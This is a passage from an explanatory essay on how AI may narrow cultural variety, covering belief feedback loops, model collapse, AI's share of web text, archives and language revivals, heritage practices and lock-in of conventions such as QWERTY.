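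A government could also combine coercion with AI. The enforced constitution that MacAskill imagines is an extreme version, but a dictatorship could interfere with what parents teach using less advanced technology. Albania's police relied partly on children happening to repeat at school what they had heard at home. A government that could search every family's messages and recordings for forbidden prayers would not need to rely on children to reveal them.

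## AI systems trained on culture that AI has shaped

AI companies train new models on text from the web and on their users' conversations and ratings. The new models then advise those same users. If earlier models have already changed what people write and prefer, later models learn from those changes and may reinforce them.

Such a feedback loop can run through people or bypass them. A teenager might adopt a chatbot's view of marriage and defend it online in her own words, and a later model might learn from her post. Or a website might publish ten thousand machine-written articles about marriage, and the later model might learn from those. The company training that model can try to filter out the articles, but it has no comparable way to filter out the teenager's post, because she wrote it herself and believes it.

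### When people hear their own beliefs back

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the feedback loop in which AI systems learn from people who have themselves learned from AI. They use "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden and colleagues, to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They attribute this to double counting. Suppose Ann suspects that most marriages end in divorce and says so to a chatbot. The chatbot's next version learns from her and many others, and tells her the same thing. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the answer was partly based on her own guess. The version after that learns from her greater certainty.

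The mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the true divorce rate. In every round, each makes a new observation with some random error. Each keeps a private average of these observations, m, held with confidence p. This confidence is the estimate's precision (one divided by its variance), and it grows in proportion to the number of observations. Each then combines m with what others report to form an overall belief ν, held with confidence q. They share only ν, so nobody can tell how much of it came from fresh observation.

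A table of numbers called the trust matrix, W, sets how much each listener relies on each source. With one AI system and three people it looks like this:

| Listener | AI | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Ann | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ₁ is how strongly the AI system learns from each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI system. A value of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The zeros mean that people do not talk to each other in this version. Beliefs then change according to two equations:

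q(new) = p(new) + W·q(old)

q(new)·ν(new) = p(new)·m(new) + W·[q(old)·ν(old)]

In the first equation, a listener's confidence comes from their own observations plus the discounted confidence of everyone they trust. The second equation combines the beliefs, giving more weight to those held more confidently.

The long-run outcome depends on how strongly a change in the AI system's confidence feeds back to it through people. If the AI system's confidence rises by one unit, each person's confidence rises by λ₂ in the next round. In the round after that, the AI system adds λ₁ times the increase of each of the N − 1 people, which comes to (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ in total. If this product is below 1, the effect fades and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the effect grows exponentially, outweighs new observations and leaves the whole group certain of a false value. This happened in all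 15 simulations that Qiu and colleagues ran with the product at 1.1.

They consider the threshold easy to cross. With 101 agents (one AI system and 100 people) and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. If trust is 0.11 in both directions, the product is 1.21 and confidence grows by about 10% a round. They also prove a version of the result in which trust differs between people and changes slowly, provided the equivalent total stays above 1.

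The threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than the example suggests. If the AI system averaged its users' beliefs instead of adding them up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂ for any number of users. The group would then cross the threshold only if people gave the AI system's answers more weight than its stated confidence warranted. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows.

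A "false" value can also be very close to the true one. With trust at 0.11, the equations give a final error that is typically about 3% of the error in one person's single observation, because a hundred people's mistakes mostly cancel out. The error is much larger if the early observations all err in the same direction, because the loop gives them most weight. A prejudice that most users shared when the loop began could therefore persist despite better evidence that arrived later.

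### What happens when trust falls

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in formally as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Their own equations imply something weaker. Multiplying the first equation by μ and subtracting it from the second gives:

q(new)·[ν(new) − μ] = p(new)·[m(new) − μ] + W·q(old)·[ν(old) − μ]

The left side is the error in the overall belief multiplied by the confidence behind it. The last term is the part inherited from the previous round. If people and developers become warier, and trust in the 101-agent example falls from 0.11 to 0.05, the product drops to 0.25. The inherited error then shrinks to a quarter of its size every two rounds, or by about half each round. It shrinks geometrically whenever trust is below the threshold.

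Beliefs recover more slowly than this suggests, because the inherited confidence shrinks at the same rate as the inherited error. The belief hardly moves until new evidence outweighs what is left of the old confidence. If trust falls to 0.05 after 200 rounds at 0.11, it takes about 25 rounds before the inherited belief counts for only half of what people think. If trust falls only to 0.09, it takes about 150. Recovery also slows the longer the loop has run. After 400 rounds at 0.11, reaching the same halfway point with trust at 0.05 takes about 50 rounds.

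One person can escape lock-in much faster, because people in the model rebuild their overall belief every round from their own observations and the AI system's answer. Anyone who ignores the AI system completely returns at once to her private average, which has been approaching the truth all along. (The printed theorem is about the private average going wrong, but its proof is about the overall belief.) Lock-in in the model therefore lasts only as long as people trust the AI system, and each person can escape without waiting for the others.

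Real people may have less evidence of their own to return to than the model assumes. In the model, Ann goes on noticing how her friends' marriages turn out. If she asks a chatbot instead, she has no private average. She also needs some reason to become suspicious, but the loop makes everyone more certain. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking, and AI systems that learn from sources other than people, could pull beliefs back towards the truth. Many cultural questions, though, have no true value μ. Nobody can measure whether unhappy couples ought to divorce, so the danger there would be a loss of variety rather than error.

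### Simulated believers and actual users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that expressed beliefs in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played every agent and the "authority" they consulted, which drew its opinions from theirs. The agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another model rated each belief from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's beliefs moved toward one end of the scale, to around 0.1 or 0.9. The agents were divided at first on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, but after 200 rounds nearly all agreed.

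The instructions made this outcome more likely by describing the authority as having expertise and requiring the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents also received no new evidence from outside. The experiment shows that such a loop can produce agreement among copies of one language model, which may be more suggestible than people.

The evidence from actual users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lay in the tree. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, which were their main focus, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose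 among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all concepts, it fell in both groups.

They then looked for sudden changes when a new version of a model replaced an old one. If newer versions return users' recent beliefs to them, diversity should start to fall faster at that point. On the main measure, it did at all three replacements they could test, though most of their other measures showed no clear effect for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount.

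These results are weak evidence for the loop. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not certain why diversity dropped, and a new version might attract people with different tasks. The measure also counts the topics people mention rather than their opinions, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate look almost identical, while one person who asks about both Lent and tax policy looks diverse. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. AI companies could run much larger tests on their own products.

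Other work suggests conditions under which variety would survive. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing style and finds that differences between authors shrink exponentially if all of them adapt to the same AI system and earn the same rewards for doing so. If their incentives differ, the differences settle at a lower level but do not vanish. For example, a novelist whose readers pay for an unusual voice has a reason to keep it that an insurance clerk may lack. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

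In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) predicts that diversity will recover after an initial loss, but only if people actively select and rework what AI gives them. AI makes ideas from different fields more alike, which also makes them easier to combine. For example, a screenwriter could put characters from a science fiction epic into the plot of a classic Western and have AI blend the dialogue. Ghafouri warns that the conditions for recovery may not arise on their own. The recovery remains a prediction, and new combinations of standard parts would not bring back a style that nobody remembered.

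### Models that learn from other models

Training AI models on text written by other models, without people in between, can damage them. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, called model collapse, widely known with experiments published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

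Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose 2 of the 100 lentil soup recipes online use cumin. A model learns from all 100 and writes 100 new ones, each with a 2% chance of including cumin. The next model learns only from the new recipes. There is a 13% chance that none of them contains cumin, in which case no later model can learn about it. If cumin survives, its share drifts up or down at random and it faces a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is just over half after five generations and about 70% after ten. If every model also learns from the original 100 recipes, cumin never disappears from the training data.

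Common features also drift. Suppose a model estimates the average length of folk songs from 100 recordings, with a typical error of 10 seconds. It then produces 100 songs, whose lengths vary around its estimate as much as the originals varied around the true average. The next model can learn from only these new songs or from all the songs so far. The last column shows what the error would be if people had recorded all the songs.

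| Generation | Latest 100 songs only | All songs so far | Same total number, all human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 14 seconds | 11 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 32 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 13 seconds | 1 second |

The error rises from 10 to 14 seconds because refitting a model once on its own output doubles the variance of its estimates, a known result that *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes. If developers keep all the data, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value, so the error stays below 13 seconds.

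*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes from this kind of evidence that keeping the original data avoids collapse, whereas some earlier researchers thought it only delayed the damage. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to find the opposite, that collapse generally persists unless the AI-made share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. Both can be right because they make different comparisons. In the table, the error stays within a limit when all songs are kept, but it is still much larger than if the same number of songs had all been human-made. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examines this difference. If developers keep adding AI output to the original data, the human share falls towards zero, yet the error need not grow without limit.

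By 2026 the dispute had narrowed to how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple class of models that collapse is unavoidable if AI output completely replaces human data, but argues that keeping even 1% of the real data makes it avoidable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of AI-made data can cause collapse, and that developers need to keep a high enough proportion of real data.

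A company that wants its products to work is unlikely to replace all its training data with AI output. It can keep its old data, choose carefully what to add, and go back to an earlier model if a new one is worse. Model collapse is reversible as long as somebody stores the original data. The larger risk is a loss that no company notices. A chatbot that can no longer describe cumin soup still answers nearly every cooking question well, so its makers have little reason to retrain it. Speakers of small languages are more vulnerable, because bad machine translations may already make up much of the text available in their language.

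### How much of the web AI now writes

Keeping human text separate from AI text requires telling them apart, and estimates of how much AI text there is vary widely. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used English-language pages from the same archive. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles.

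| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
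| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. A third of new pages can contain AI text while the share of all pages is much lower, because many old pages are still online. Graphite counts only articles that are mainly AI-generated, while the others include text that AI has edited.

The gap between 33% and 10% is harder to explain, since both studies used the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detector missed. It caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in their tests, but correcting the 10% for that would raise it only to about 13%. The detector's settings probably matter more. Bestvater's team used a setting that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, according to the methodology Pew Research Center published with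 the study. Visokay's team used one that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which seems much less strict, and then adjusted for the false alarms.

Estimates for other languages are even less reliable. Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI text in the non-English tests, which used output from 2023 models and left out French, Spanish and Japanese. The 35% figure for dated pages may not be typical of all pages, because only 10% to 15% carry a date.

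The studies agree that AI's share of online text rose steeply after 2022, but not on whether it is still rising. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that its share of all pages is growing by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than before. Both could be true, because AI's share of all pages can keep rising as new AI text accumulates, even if its share of new articles is steady.

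AI text is also concentrated in places that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites, and about 6% of American government and university pages. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google results. Developers who want mostly human text can therefore still find plenty of it by choosing sites carefully.

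### Records that end in 2021

A mostly human sample is not good enough for some purposes. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a free database of how often people used each word in more than 40 languages. 404 Media lists its sources as Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit. Speer stopped updating it in 2024, partly because of AI text. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that the last version is still available. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also objected to companies that gather other people's writing to train AI, and did not want wordfreq to help such a project or be mistaken for one.

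The database describes language up to 2021, so a linguist can still use it to see how common a word was before ChatGPT. To measure how common the word is among people now, she has to separate their writing from AI text, and a small error in doing so could distort the count for any word that chatbots use unusually often.

Opinion surveys face a similar problem, because many of them rely on paid, anonymous participants online. Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed participants on one such platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had given before ChatGPT. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that completed whole surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or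 fake respondents.

Pollsters can keep out answers written by AI by interviewing people in person, or by inviting them by post and confirming who they are. This costs more, but it works for the same reason that supervised exams work. It doesn't keep out opinions that AI helped to form, because respondents may have discussed the question with a chatbot the week before.

Text from before 2022 is free of both problems, and people have begun to treat it as a special resource. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of it, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. He named the site after low-background steel, which is steel made before the first nuclear tests put fallout into the air. Physicists have salvaged it from old ships for sensitive instruments. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021 and, because the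 pages predated 2022, treated almost everything that looked like AI text as a false alarm.

These collections are an imperfect human baseline. Search engines and recommendation systems had already influenced what people wrote by 2021. The collections also contain far more English than Gujarati, and very little of what people say at home or know how to do with their hands. But they are cheap to copy, and if libraries and archives keep several copies, people will still be able to read them in 2100.

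Archives can't provide new records of people whom AI has not influenced. Suppose 40% of people surveyed in 2021 thought adults should take in their ageing parents, and only 25% thought so in 2031. Comparing the surveys would show that opinion had changed, but not what people would have thought in 2031 without AI, because housing costs, family sizes and politics would have changed too. To find that out, researchers would need people who had lived through the same ten years without AI.

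Few people remain uninfluenced by AI, and they are not typical. The Amish, for example, differ from their neighbours in many ways besides how much they use AI. Someone in a city who refuses to use AI still reads posts that other people wrote with its help and talks to friends who ask it for advice. Researchers could pay randomly chosen volunteers to give up AI for several months and compare them with others who kept using it. That would measure how using AI affects individuals in a society where it is common, but it would not show what the society would have been like without AI.

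This gap affects whether people would ever want to undo a change. A family that can compare its letters from 2019 with those from 2031 can see that the later ones are smoother and more alike, and may decide to write differently. If its views on duty or marriage also shifted over those years, the family can see the shift in the letters but not its cause, and may reasonably conclude that it changed its mind on its own.

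## Archives and heritage institutions

A letter from 2019 can show a family how it used to write, but whether an old record lets people take up the old way again depends on what they want back. A poem survives if its words do. A recipe for rye bread may include an instruction to knead the dough until it feels right, a feeling that an experienced baker recognises but cannot fully describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and people mostly acquire it by working beside someone who has it. Even a perfect loaf would not bring back a village's Saturday gatherings at a shared oven, or what the bread meant to the people waiting there.

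In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists in British laboratories who were trying to copy a new type of laser. Journals had published its design, but none of the physicists got one working from the articles alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built one. People who revive a language may have no speaker to ask.

### Hebrew, which never lost its readers

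Hebrew is the most successful language revival so far, and it began with unusual advantages. After Rome crushed a Jewish revolt in AD 135, Hebrew was nobody's mother tongue for more than 1,700 years, according to *Language Revival and Multiple Causation*. But Jews kept praying, studying and writing in it, and those from different countries occasionally used it to talk to each other. Late nineteenth-century revivers therefore had the Bible, prayers, legal debates and poetry, along with many people who had learned to read them aloud as children.

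Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881, where he and his wife decided to speak only Hebrew. National Geographic describes their son as the first native speaker in almost 2,000 years. The family soon ran out of words. Ben-Yehuda coined many hundreds, including those for doll, ice cream and omelette, according to the Academy of the Hebrew Language's *Innovations in Hebrew and the Dictionary*. Biblical Hebrew had about 7,000 words and modern Hebrew has about 33,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The Israeli academy continuing the unprecedented revival of the Hebrew language*. *Hebrew Language Day*, from Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives more than 75,000 for modern Hebrew, so the count evidently depends on what qualifies as a word.

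The revivers also brought in habits from the languages they grew up with, especially Yiddish. *Hybridity versus Revivability* argues that most of the forms in today's language are Semitic, but many of the patterns for combining them are European. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann therefore prefers to call the language "Israeli", and in *Sleeping beauties awake* (2012) he describes it as very different from biblical Hebrew. Most Israeli linguists still call it a revival.

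By 2022 Hebrew was the native language of 55% of Israel's 5.9 million adults, up from 49% in 2011, according to Israel365 News' *Some immigrants, Arabs avoid getting medical and state services* (2022). Old Hebrew texts made the language's revival possible, but they had been available for centuries without anyone raising children in Hebrew. The early settlers came from many countries and needed a common language, which their children learned in Hebrew schools.

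### Two languages with no speakers left

The last fluent speaker of Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had died about 150 years before Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the tribe, co-founded a project in 1993 to revive it. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) describes the written records she could use, including a Wampanoag Bible that the Puritan minister John Eliot published in the 1660s. Many Wampanoag people had also learned to write, and they left land deeds and legal agreements in their own language. Nobody knew how the language had sounded. Baird studied linguistics and used evidence from related languages to fill gaps in the grammar.

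Baird's project has a dictionary of more than 10,000 words, and at least 500 students have taken its classes. She thinks about nine people speak well enough to help others learn, in a nation that had more than 2,000 members in 2016, according to PRI (2016). Her daughter Mae, born in 2004, was the first native speaker in over a century.

The last speakers of Myaamia, the language of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, had died by the early 1960s. No sound recordings of them exist, according to The Language Conservancy's *The Last, First Miami Speakers*, but missionaries and others had been writing the language down for about 270 years. Their manuscripts were scattered across North America, in French and English and a dozen spelling systems. VOA's *Coining New Words Key to Revitalizing Native American Languages* reports that one French missionary dictionary went unnoticed in a Quebec archive until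 1999.

The manuscripts were useful only because someone thought they were worth reading. David Costa began collecting them as a graduate student in the late 1980s, when few linguists saw any point in studying a language without speakers. He supported himself by working as a file clerk, according to *The Miami Awakening* (2024), a post on the Myaamia community's blog, Aacimotaatiiyankwi. He sent his dissertation to Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe who was teaching the language to his children at home. The tribe's database now holds more than 100,000 words and phrases.

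Baldwin told Toll (2026), in *We're Living People with The Past, Not a People from The Past*, that some of the material may never make sense to anyone. The community has also had to invent words, such as one for a computer that means "that thing that thinks fast". When someone asked how to call a sick relative a warrior, the staff looked for another way to express the idea, because a literal translation would have brought in an English habit of describing illness as a war. After thirty years with the documents, they have developed a sense of what sounds Myaamia.

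There is no reliable count of fluent speakers. Shea, Mosley-Howard and Hirata-Edds, in *A community-driven approach to assessing language and cultural revitalization*, consider it too early to measure proficiency because, for now, people use the language mainly to strengthen their ties to their community. The tribe has about 7,000 citizens, and Baldwin (2026), in *Reflecting on Myaamia Language Revitalization Efforts*, writes that some of its children have never known a time without the language. He also says that the community does not want to become its ancestors. By that standard, the invented words are part of the recovery, although exactly what a Miami family said at dinner in 1750 is permanently lost.

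### Fogbank and the limits of instructions

Even a wealthy government can keep inadequate records of its own work. In the 2000s the United States began refurbishing the W76 nuclear warhead and needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that its factories had last made in the 1980s. According to Fox News, government auditors found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) put the cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

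Engineers pieced together a process from the surviving records, but the material it produced was faulty. According to Historic Mysteries, the original Fogbank had contained an important impurity, and modern cleaning of the ingredients had removed its source. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone. Their problem was different from the baker's, since she knows that the feel of the dough matters.

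The engineers did solve the problem. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nukewatch, a group critical of nuclear weapons, took this as evidence that officials had exaggerated the crisis and only needed to make Fogbank a priority. That seems fair, but the engineers had a large budget and tests that could show when the material was wrong. A revived dance or language has no comparable test once everyone who knew the original has died.

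Better records help preserve know-how, but people who have done the work may still matter. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures left by the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores for warheads. A manager who had worked at the plant later joined the leadership of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and he says his experience making cores at Rocky Flats was key to his work.

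### A shrine that carpenters keep rebuilding

The Ise shrine in Japan has kept its builders' skills in use for most of the past 1,300 years. About every twenty years, carpenters build new copies of its main buildings on an adjacent plot and then dismantle the old ones. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's swords, textiles and ornaments. A carpenter who helps at twenty can take on skilled work at forty and direct others at sixty. If the interval were sixty years, hardly anyone would take part twice.

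Repetition has weaknesses that storage lacks. Each team learns from the previous one, so small changes can accumulate, and a long interruption can prevent skills from being passed on. Civil wars halted the rebuilding for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. When it resumed, nobody who had worked on the last set of buildings was alive, so the builders must have relied on documents and on skills that carpenters had kept up elsewhere.

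UNESCO treats documents and living practices separately. Its Memory of the World Register lists documents, such as Anne Frank's diaries, and its experts assess whether each one is authentic and important to the world. A diary that someone rewrote would lose much of its value. UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage covers practices and skills that communities regard as their own, pass on and continually recreate, so a song may change as long as people keep singing it. A government that nominates a practice must show that the community took part in the nomination and agreed to it.

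UNESCO's convention on intangible cultural heritage asks governments to keep practices viable, for example through teaching. In 2020, UNESCO listed the skills that Japanese craftspeople use to conserve wooden buildings. But a listing does not come with wages for apprentices, and it could not bring back the Cambodian court dances that were lost when their performers died.

### Web archives under pressure

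Much of the record of present-day culture exists only online, where it disappears quickly. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the largest effort to save such pages, the Wayback Machine, which had stored a trillion of them by late 2025.

The Archive's saved web pages have survived a difficult few years. In September 2024 a US appeals court ruled against its lending of scanned books, after publishers had made it withdraw about 500,000 titles. The next month hackers took data on 31 million user accounts, and the site went offline for days. In 2025 the US government cancelled a grant to the Archive as part of wider cuts to the National Endowment for the Humanities, the agency the Myaamia team had turned to for help with its database software.

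News publishers are now stopping the Internet Archive from saving new pages. The New York Times has blocked it completely since late 2025 (The Next Web, *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*). An early count found 241 news sites restricting the Archive (Techdirt, *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*), and a later one found 340 local outlets alone (TagTeam, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*). Reddit has blocked it too, because it sells its users' conversations to AI companies and doesn't want them to get a free copy from the Archive.

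The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. *Over 340 local news outlets block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that no publisher has confirmed a case. The fear has some basis, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Archive in major AI training sets. The Archive says it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for abuse.

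A newspaper usually keeps its own copy of a blocked article, so the article does not vanish immediately. But newspapers sometimes edit or delete stories without saying so, and the digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that the archived page is often the only reliable record of the original. A newspaper that closes may also shut down its website. National libraries offer some protection. British law, for instance, lets them copy websites without permission. But libraries are vulnerable too. The British Library's web archive was unavailable for more than a year after criminals attacked the library's computers in October 2023.

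### When AI fills the gaps

AI could save archivists a great deal of work. Aacimotaatiiyankwi's *From the Archives* (2025) describes a process in which one person types out each Myaamia manuscript exactly as written, a colleague translates the French, and linguists then work out the grammar. Software could draft the transcriptions and translations for people to check. It can also suggest missing text. In 2022, a team led by DeepMind tested a program called Ithaca on Greek inscriptions with some letters hidden. Historians restored 25% of the gaps correctly on their own and 72% with the program's suggestions.

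The program alone was right 62% of the time, so an editor who accepted its first suggestion every time would often print something false. Scholars put restored letters in square brackets to show readers what is conjecture. If someone copies the text without the brackets, readers can mistake the conjecture for evidence.

Some methods carry less of this risk. Since 2023, researchers have used AI to read scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal. Their software looks for traces of ink in small patches of a scan and works without any knowledge of Greek, so it is unlikely to invent a plausible sentence. Specialists then read the letters. A language model is more dangerous here because it is so good at producing plausible sentences. If it got 1% of 100,000 dictionary entries wrong, the dictionary would contain 1,000 errors, many of them as convincing as the correct entries. Native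 speakers can catch such errors, as Seediq speakers did when a chatbot mixed up their dialects, but Myaamia has no native speakers left.

The Myaamia Center already has a good safeguard. It keeps scans and transcriptions in a fixed archive and puts new words in a separate "living dictionary". If the community liked a word that AI suggested, it could go into the dictionary, and children might one day use it as naturally as Israelis use Ben-Yehuda's word for ice cream. Putting it in the archive would do harm because later learners would mistake it for something their ancestors said.

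### From a record to a living practice

An archive can secure only the first of the four conditions of reversal, a surviving record, and only while someone pays to maintain it and people can still read it. It can also help with ability, as the Wampanoag and Myaamia revivals show, and with desire. Baldwin's interest in Myaamia grew after he found several pages of vocabulary among his late grandfather's belongings. But those pages had been there for years, and most people who inherit such papers do not learn a language from them.

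Coordination among speakers has to come from outside the archives. When Baldwin's children slipped into English at home, he and his wife could draw them back by asking in Myaamia how to say it. He couldn't do this for the adults in his evening classes, who went home to English-speaking families. Leanne Hinton, a linguist who has worked on several Native American languages, told The Saturday Evening Post that she doubts whole communities will ever speak such languages again. She expects that a few people in each generation will learn them well and teach others.

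## Conventions that hold because everyone else follows them

A convention is a practice that each person follows mainly because others do. Driving on the left and giving presents at weddings are conventions. So is speaking a particular language, which is why Baldwin's evening students got little use out of Myaamia at home. A convention can persist even if nearly everyone would prefer a different one, because whoever changes first is worse off.

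### How an early lead can decide the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) examined technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains a simple version in which people choose one at a time between technologies A and B. At the start, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to half of the people, and the reverse is true for the other half. Each technology's value then rises by 1 for every ten people who have chosen it.

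Early adopters each choose the technology they prefer, so the lead changes at random. Once either technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs personal taste and all later adopters choose it. If people who prefer one technology and people who prefer the other arrive in random order, reaching that lead takes about 440 choices on average, and nobody can tell beforehand which technology will win.

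That outcome disappoints some people, but neither technology is worse overall. In another version everyone has the same tastes, and B is better only once it has become popular:

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly more valuable and leaves B at 4, so the next person chooses A too. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next person. B would have been worth 31 to that person if the other 90 had all chosen it instead.

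### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and new designs were removing the original reason for the layout. One rival keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in its main row, which can spell more than 70% of English words.

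Touch typing, which is much faster than hunting for keys with four fingers, developed on QWERTY machines. Offices bought typewriters that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily learn a new layout.

David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a later rival, the Dvorak keyboard. Typists who switched reportedly made up the cost of retraining within ten days. If so, offices had been wasting their typists' effort for decades.

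*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Puffert agrees that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. On either estimate, retraining might not be worthwhile. But Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing schools taught it first. QWERTY may well have become the standard by accident, but this seems to have done little harm.

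Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. If people can see that another option is better and can switch to it at a reasonable cost, somebody can usually profit by helping them switch. A company that owned technology B in the table would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to choose B over A. Later adopters would find B at least as good as A without a subsidy, and the company could recover its money by charging them more. If no such arrangement is worth its cost, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the outcome inefficient, however much people regret it. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory experiments and found none.

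Puffert gives a stronger example of costly lock-in: the small coal wagons on Britain's railways. One study he cites estimates that replacing them with large modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected their right to use them, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

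The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is less available for many old cultural practices, because nobody owns them. A company that sells an AI letter-writing service can offer it below cost until people come to expect polished letters, but nobody can expect to recover the cost of subsidising the habit of writing one's own letters.

### AI systems as partners in a convention

A convention has a tipping point, the share of people who must switch before the rest follow on their own. This example, with invented numbers, shows how AI could move that point. Suppose people in a profession send each other long formal letters but would all prefer to send short plain ones. Two correspondents gain 1 each if both write formally and 1.5 each if both write plainly. If their styles differ, neither gains, because one of them takes offence.

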